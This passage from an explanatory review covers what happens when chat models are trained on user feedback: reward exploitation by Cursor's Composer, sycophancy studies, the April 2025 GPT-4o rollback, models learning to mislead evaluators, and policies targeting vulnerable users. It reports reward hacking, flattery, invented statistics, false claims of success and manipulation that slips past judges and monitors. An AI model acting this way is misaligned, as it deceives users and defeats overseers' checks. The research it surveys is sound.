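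These opinions went out of date quickly. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 chose correctly in 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but in only 57.2% of October's. On data from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than chance. The policy also did better when trained on prompts from users of the latest version rather than earlier versions, which raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% in an A/B test.

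### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, the team calculated how often a preference model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt. They calculated this win rate separately for prompts from the public and for internal traffic, which came from annotators, researchers and content specialists. The table compares the win rates with the A/B results for all eight public releases.

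| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

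Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the worst result for depth. Depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the fall was probably real but may have been slight. More notably, there was no improvement with users, although the win rate had suggested a large one. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies on which the preference model was unreliable.

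A second preference model, which reads both replies together instead of scoring each separately, favoured version 12 on 66.8% of user traffic, so it didn't reveal the problem. Of these scores, only the low win rate on internal traffic suggested that something was wrong.

Afterwards the team set a ceiling of 65% for a new version's win rate over the old one, as judged by the reward model, with 60% as the ideal. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit and restored the gains, but their results show version 14 at 68.1% on user traffic, with the largest rise in breadth of any release. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well.

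Three of the eight releases went above the ceiling, and two of those were among the most successful. The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version. But with only one failure, it is unclear how well either rule would catch the next one.

The other results show progress, though not all of it came from better conversation. Six of the eight releases had higher estimates for both breadth and depth. But version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison with a text-only version, about as much as the whole release gained. The characters also became better at staying in role, as replies that broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

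### Whether to trust users or experts

Han and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback optimizes for the wrong people's preferences, because annotators follow researchers' guidelines and their priorities may differ from those of the product's users. Pang and colleagues add that current users resemble future users more closely than crowd workers do, and that their reactions cost nothing extra to collect.

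Experts are also an imperfect standard. When three annotators judged the same pairs for CharacterFlywheel, one of the preference models matched a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only 60% of the time. It matched 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed, so much of its apparent error was disagreement among the people it was supposed to imitate.

Even so, Nie and colleagues decided against using live reactions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They found several biases:

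- Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups came at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The team links this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after adding a thumbs-up reward to GPT-4o's training.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could make good predictions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
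- Predictions depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

The first two biases fit the results with Love reactions, where the assistant asked fewer questions and said more goodbyes. They are also the easiest to exploit, because the policy controls whether a reply asks a question or says goodbye. A bonus that depends only on the earlier conversation is less dangerous under GRPO. All the replies in a group have the same history, so the bonus cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

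*Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of a role-play model by the Chinese AI company MiniMax, reports similar problems. Training directly on likes, session time or the number of turns tended to produce "clickbait" or make all the characters alike. MiniMax now has a large team of annotators use the product as ordinary users would. The company corrects their reactions for habits such as the time of day they work, discards badly written replies that the annotators enjoyed, and stops training when the replies become less varied. In its data, session time predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns did.

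MiniMax also found that a model that is better by the company's own standards can still fail live tests. Long-term users knew their characters' voices so well that a sudden change of style felt wrong, and some switched back to the old model. A familiar voice may be a large part of what makes a character good for these users, so their switching back may be more than inertia.

Reactions are more informative when they record a useful result. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trains its coding agent Composer on live use and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually got some use out of it, whereas a heart or a long conversation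 is weaker evidence that the user benefited.

Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. The training program at first ignored examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Meta's Love reward, by contrast, led the model to ask fewer questions. Neither reward depended on whether the user's request was unclear.

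Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users. In a simulated test, cheating just raises the score, whereas people trying to get work done will object. Their example supports this only partly, since they noticed that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code. Users' objections can correct a policy only if the reward reflects them, and Meta's users were giving the cheerful assistant more hearts.

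### Whether engagement does people any good

Measuring engagement more accurately would not settle whether it is worth pursuing. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that immediate approval works well as a reward when a user can judge the result at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. They object to using it for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where people may prefer to hear something that serves them badly. A good mentor sometimes says unwelcome things, and a reward based on the user's next reaction discourages that.

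The consequences that matter, such as regret or progress towards a goal, appear days or weeks later. This delay makes credit assignment even harder, and most companies don't ask users about these consequences. Companies therefore train on plentiful signals. They also have a commercial incentive to do so, since a company that wants people to return has little reason to reward a system for ending a conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being.

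Ending conversations is a particular concern in emotional support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study, points out that human conversations have natural stopping points and that clinicians leave time between sessions for patients to practise coping alone. One participant complained that every chat ended with a series of questions. A reward for Love reactions might reduce those questions, but it would do so by encouraging the chatbot to say goodbye whether or not the person was ready to leave.

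Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare; the most common kind, in which the assistant might distort the user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations and often involved agreeing with something the user already believed. Conversations with the potential for such distortion received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. This is a correlation among users who chose to give feedback, but it is what one would expect if users reward agreement.

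The best experimental evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

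In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they became more attached to them, reporting more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

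An engagement reward could easily favour the warmer versions, because a short test would capture most of their early appeal and attachment might keep people coming back after they had begun to enjoy the conversations less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overstate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

Engagement still has value because enjoyment is a benefit, and people who open an entertainment app may not be looking for better health. Participants in the trial talked with the chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day. The researchers had also adjusted the versions they used directly, so the trial didn't test a policy trained on engagement. The clearest lesson for companies is that an engaging chatbot isn't necessarily helpful, because participants rated the two qualities separately and only the ratings for engagement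 improved.

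## When the policy learns to influence the user

When users supply the reward, a policy can earn more by giving better replies, but also by changing what users believe or feel. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan and can rate its reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A policy trained on those ratings could learn to praise the plan, or to support its advice with invented market figures so that a poor answer looks well researched. It could also learn to praise weak plans only when the user seems easily convinced, and criticise them honestly for everyone else.

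Flattery is the easiest of the three behaviors to notice, because anyone who reads the conversation can see it. Only someone who checks will find the invented figures that mislead users about quality. Praise aimed at easily swayed users is harder still to catch, because an evaluator who reads a random sample of conversations will mostly see honest criticism. The evidence also gets thinner in that order. Flattery reached ChatGPT's users in 2025, misleading answers have appeared in experiments with human raters, and targeting has appeared in simulations.

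### Agreement in the preference data

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) measured it in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when users said they liked it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

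To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train preference models. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then predicted people's choices with

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

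where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People's choices therefore encouraged both honesty and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

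Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a convincing sycophantic reply above a correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic replies, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the false beliefs, so flattery can't explain their choices. They had no internet access and probably couldn't tell which reply was right.

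Optimising replies against this preference model had mixed effects. One form of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, fell when the team picked the best of up to 32 replies but rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### When optimisation increases agreement

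Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. With a KL penalty of price $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with probability $p$. The probability of agreement then changes by

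$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big).$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies that agree, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over replies that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all replies.

If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing replies all score 1 point higher than corrections, training with a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 40%. Halving the weight raises it to 65%. With $\beta = 1$, a reference model that agrees 1% of the time reaches only 2.7%, because $p(1-p)$ is small when the agreement rate $p$ is close to zero.

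A reward that favours corrections on average can still increase sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 1, while one in ten agreeing replies is charming enough to score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing replies 0.5. With weak optimisation ($\beta = 5$), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With stronger optimisation ($\beta = 1$), it rises to 59%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few charming replies. This may be why the effects in the 2023 study depended on the optimisation method, though neither study tested that explanation.

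Shapira and colleagues' experiments found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour shifted in every configuration tested. Their theory treats training as an ideal optimiser, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size in a particular product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy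 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with other changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

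An invented example shows how this could happen. The primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.82. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.85 to 0.75. The flattering reply wins whenever the thumbs reward has more than a third of the total weight.

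The company's checks before release mostly looked favourable:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
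| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because the company's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used for the new reward.

The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither of its statements includes the weights of the rewards, sycophancy scores from before and after the update, or results for a version trained without the thumbs reward. They also leave some doubt about whether that reward was new. In its first statement, OpenAI described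 thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as an established part of how it teaches its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it presents the thumbs reward as an addition in this update.

The suspicion about thumbs-ups is still reasonable, because training on Love reactions made Meta's assistant more effusive, and Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give thumbs-ups where flattery is common. But without a comparison in which only the thumbs reward changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

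OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-ups as a reward.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

Sycophancy was still common in open models in late 2026. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released models. It measured whether a model abandons an answer when the user objects. Base models rarely did, but every version with further training did to some extent.

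This further training includes imitation of example conversations as well as preference training, so the finding doesn't show that rewards alone cause the sycophancy. Yao and colleagues also found a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, which fits earlier reports of sycophancy in base models.

When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This need not contradict the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which training hardly changes a reference model that is sure to correct the user. The uncertainty that matters in their formula is about how to respond to an objection, and a model can have it even when it was confident of its first answer.

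The problem also occurs in closed assistants. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations with Claude from December 2025, well after the GPT-4o episode. Agreement with the user created a risk of distorted beliefs more often than invented information did. In the most serious cases, Claude confirmed stories of surveillance and persecution over dozens of exchanges, while users kept asking for reassurance and adding to the story. These cases were rare, and the study doesn't measure how Claude's training produced them.

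Researchers don't always mean the same thing by sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring it and criticised the field for not studying how people perceive models' replies. A model that changes its answer under pressure may not give the most undeserved praise, so a single sycophancy score can mislead.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied how people react to sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. Participants who received it rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggests that one reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A reward based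 on ratings or return visits would favour the sycophantic advice, even though it made people less willing to repair the conflict.

### Answers that only look right

When a user has no opinion for the policy to agree with, the policy can still raise its reward by making a wrong answer more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training teaches a policy to do this without any instruction to deceive.

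In one task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers could check both kinds of answer against the correct solution, but they trained the model on substitutes for that check. For reading, they used two reward models based on human judgements, one made for the task and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

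They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The judges earned more money for correct judgements. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors: before, after | Wrong answers accepted: before, after |
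|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong in 58.5% of their judgements, which is worse than chance.

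Training made the models better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, a model might defend one option and end up arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and included invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

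Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward, and these became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong. The flawed rewards therefore caused most of the problem.

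The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models and strict time limits, and evaluators with more time would presumably catch more errors. But many chatbot users spend even less time checking an answer and get no bonus for judging it correctly. The evaluators also read finished answers rather than talking with the model, so the study doesn't show how well a policy could persuade them over several turns.

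### Training a seller to mislead less

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, studied whole conversations and then trained a model to deceive less. Their measure, belief misalignment, looks at what a listener believes and compares it with the truth:

$$R_{\text{mis}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big).$$

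Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the double bars denote the sum of the differences.

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts out 50% sure of each, so the total error is 1. After the seller sends two messages mostly about storage space and parking, the buyer is 60% sure of the garden and 90% sure of the garage, so the error is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and the score is 0.15. The seller may not have told an outright lie. In the experiments, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

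Belief misalignment correlated more strongly than four other measures with people's ratings of deception in 60 conversations. Its correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the number of false statements.

The next table compares two Llama models that were not told to deceive. It shows each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Task | 8 billion parameters: before, after | 70 billion parameters: before, after |
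|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.44, 0.13 | 0.52, 0.33 |
| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Dividing items | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can increase deception when deception helps with the task. For these two models, it did so only in house selling. Scores fell in five of the other six comparisons and stayed the same in one. Those six include the item-dividing game, where Lewis and colleagues had seen a negotiator feign interest in worthless items. Instruction tuning reduced deception more often than it increased it, but house selling is the task most like a commercial use.

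The researchers therefore chose that task for reinforcement learning. The seller talked to a simulated buyer for several turns, and training penalised belief misalignment over the whole conversation.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of selected conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
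| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Misalignment fell by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Multi-turn training, which can teach a policy to manipulate, can also teach it to inform if the reward depends on what the listener ends up believing. Instructing a model to be truthful was less reliable, and a 70-billion-parameter model with such instructions scored 0.75.

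Abdulhai and colleagues say that the gain came without a significant loss in performance, although the task reward fell by about a quarter. Some of that drop may well have come from honest sellers persuading fewer buyers to visit unsuitable houses. The training procedure probably contributed too, because a version trained only to maximise the task reward also scored 0.40. Imitating selected conversations lost some of the honesty but kept all of the task reward.

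The evidence comes from one task, in which the buyer is naive by design and a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs. A seller could learn to score well on those estimates while still misleading people. The measure also requires a list of true facts, which is easy to supply for a house but not for advice about a marriage.

### Singling out users who can be swayed

A policy that flatters everyone will annoy some users, and their low ratings will discourage the flattery. If the policy can tell users apart, it can avoid those ratings by flattering only the users who respond well. To test whether this would happen, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been safety-trained and trained it further on simulated users' reactions.

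In each round, language models playing the users rated the conversations. The training program treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then made replies from the first group more likely and those from the second less likely. At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that a policy could exploit.

| Setting | What led to higher ratings | What the policy learned |
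|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Personal advice | The user tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

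The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost never shown it outside the advice setting. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting most users prefer good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to give it to them and treat the others properly. It could recognise these users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a further test, the policy still learned to target users when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

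Some invented ratings show why this pays and why it is hard to see. Suppose the 2% rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and good advice 8. The average ratings are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{good advice for all:}\quad & 0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 8 = 7.94,\\
\text{encouragement for all:}\quad & 0.02 \times 9 + 0.98 \times 2 = 2.14,\\
\text{encouragement for the 2\%:}\quad & 0.02 \times 9 + 0.98 \times 8 = 8.02.
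\end{aligned}$$

Targeting has the highest average, but only by 0.08. A company that watched the average would see a tiny improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. In the therapy setting with 2% exploitable users, the trained model scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data as a remedy improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in therapy, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Another remedy, removing conversations that an LLM judge considered harmful, worked better in some settings. For bookings it stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge was less likely to detect.

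Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to users. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good. This reasoning may not be what produced the reply, so it is poor evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it shows that a monitor looking for openly malicious plans could miss the behaviour.

Feedback from real users is riskier in one respect than feedback from paid annotators. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will score a reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users reveal a great deal about themselves over a conversation, and a memory feature preserves it, so a policy can also exploit weaknesses particular to one user.

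*Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have the potential to distort the users' beliefs, values or actions. This doesn't show that Claude targets vulnerable users, since people in distress ask different questions and may press harder for agreement. To test for targeting, researchers would have to give the assistant the same request with different information about the user.

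### Competing for an audience

A company may care less about a user's rating than about whether its message beats a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. Imitating the winners is a simpler method than the reinforcement learning in the other studies, but the audience's choice plays the same role as a reward.

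The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages for problems. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before training and after the second kind of training.

| Problem | Qwen: before, after | Llama: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
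| False information in elections | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| False information on social media | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in false information on social media. That figure describes Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is large but leaves more than 95% of its posts without false information. Llama's false posts became less common after the same training. Populist language is also a debatable sign of harm because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

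A repeat of the experiment used simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of a life story. Training still increased populist language by 19% and product misrepresentation by 18% on average. False information in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competition made some problems worse with both audiences, but its effect on others depended on the audience.

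El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it about 56% of the time, so in this case the simulation predicted the gain in persuasiveness well.

Dishonesty looks more like a by-product of training than the main reason the pitches became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in these pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in every thousand, which is far too few to account for a six-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, though the check may have missed milder exaggeration.

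### From simulated users to real ones

The simulations show that common training methods can find manipulative tactics when feedback rewards them, but not how often real feedback does so. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, made the booking tool fail every time, and concede that their advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of exploitable users was enough for the model to learn manipulation. But that result came from the therapy setting, where every request came with notes that identified exploitable users. In real conversations, such clues would be patchier and users' reactions less consistent.

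Simulated audiences could make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge to catch and punish a fabrication. Language models playing users were also more agreeable than people in earlier comparisons. On the other hand, a deployed assistant may have months of memories about a user and feedback from millions of others, which none of these experiments reproduced. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

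Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to exploit distressed people, but they can test existing models on volunteers in safer settings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health, with real stakes for some decisions. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour. A model could fail with many such tactics or succeed with few, so counting them alone would not show how much influence it has.

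## Methods for keeping a policy from exploiting its reward

Dialogue policies that end up flattering users, padding their replies or repeating the same question often improve early in training. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, but real quality peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Developers can stop training near the peak. They can also combine several reward models so that an error in one has less effect, cap each reward at a target level, or look for exploits during training and penalise them.

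### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, described the curve mathematically. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between replies. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

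They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. One way to optimise was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Best-of-$n$ sampling then peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ with a gain of 1, and by $d = 4$ the whole gain has gone. A distance of 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Halving $\beta$ would move the peak to $d = 4$ and double the gain.

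The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Simple random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring replies would still improve quality, though by less than the scores increased. The fall suggests that the proxy's errors are more systematic on the unusual replies that strong optimisation finds.

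In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point. Policies trained with different penalties scored about the same, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

### When to stop

Early stopping requires a measure of quality other than the proxy reward. Asking people to rate fresh replies throughout training is the most direct measure, but it is expensive. Meta used a cheaper rule of thumb, a 65% ceiling on a new version's win rate.

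Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}.$$

Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $M$ draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of $\log M$, because each new draw is less likely to exceed the best so far. Comparisons identify the good draws, so they limit the gain in the same way.

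More data therefore allows only a little more KL divergence, because each additional unit requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the possible gain by only about 3%, if the policy uses the extra divergence. A policy that diverges further than the data supports risks over-optimisation.

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments covered replies to the opening messages of chats, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people. The formula may be less reliable for long conversations, where the policy's earlier replies affect the messages it has to answer next.

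Even with a perfect measure of quality, early stopping can only pick the best checkpoint from a training run, so getting a better policy requires a better reward.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same reply. If their errors differ, a reply that fools one of them should not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine $k$ scores:

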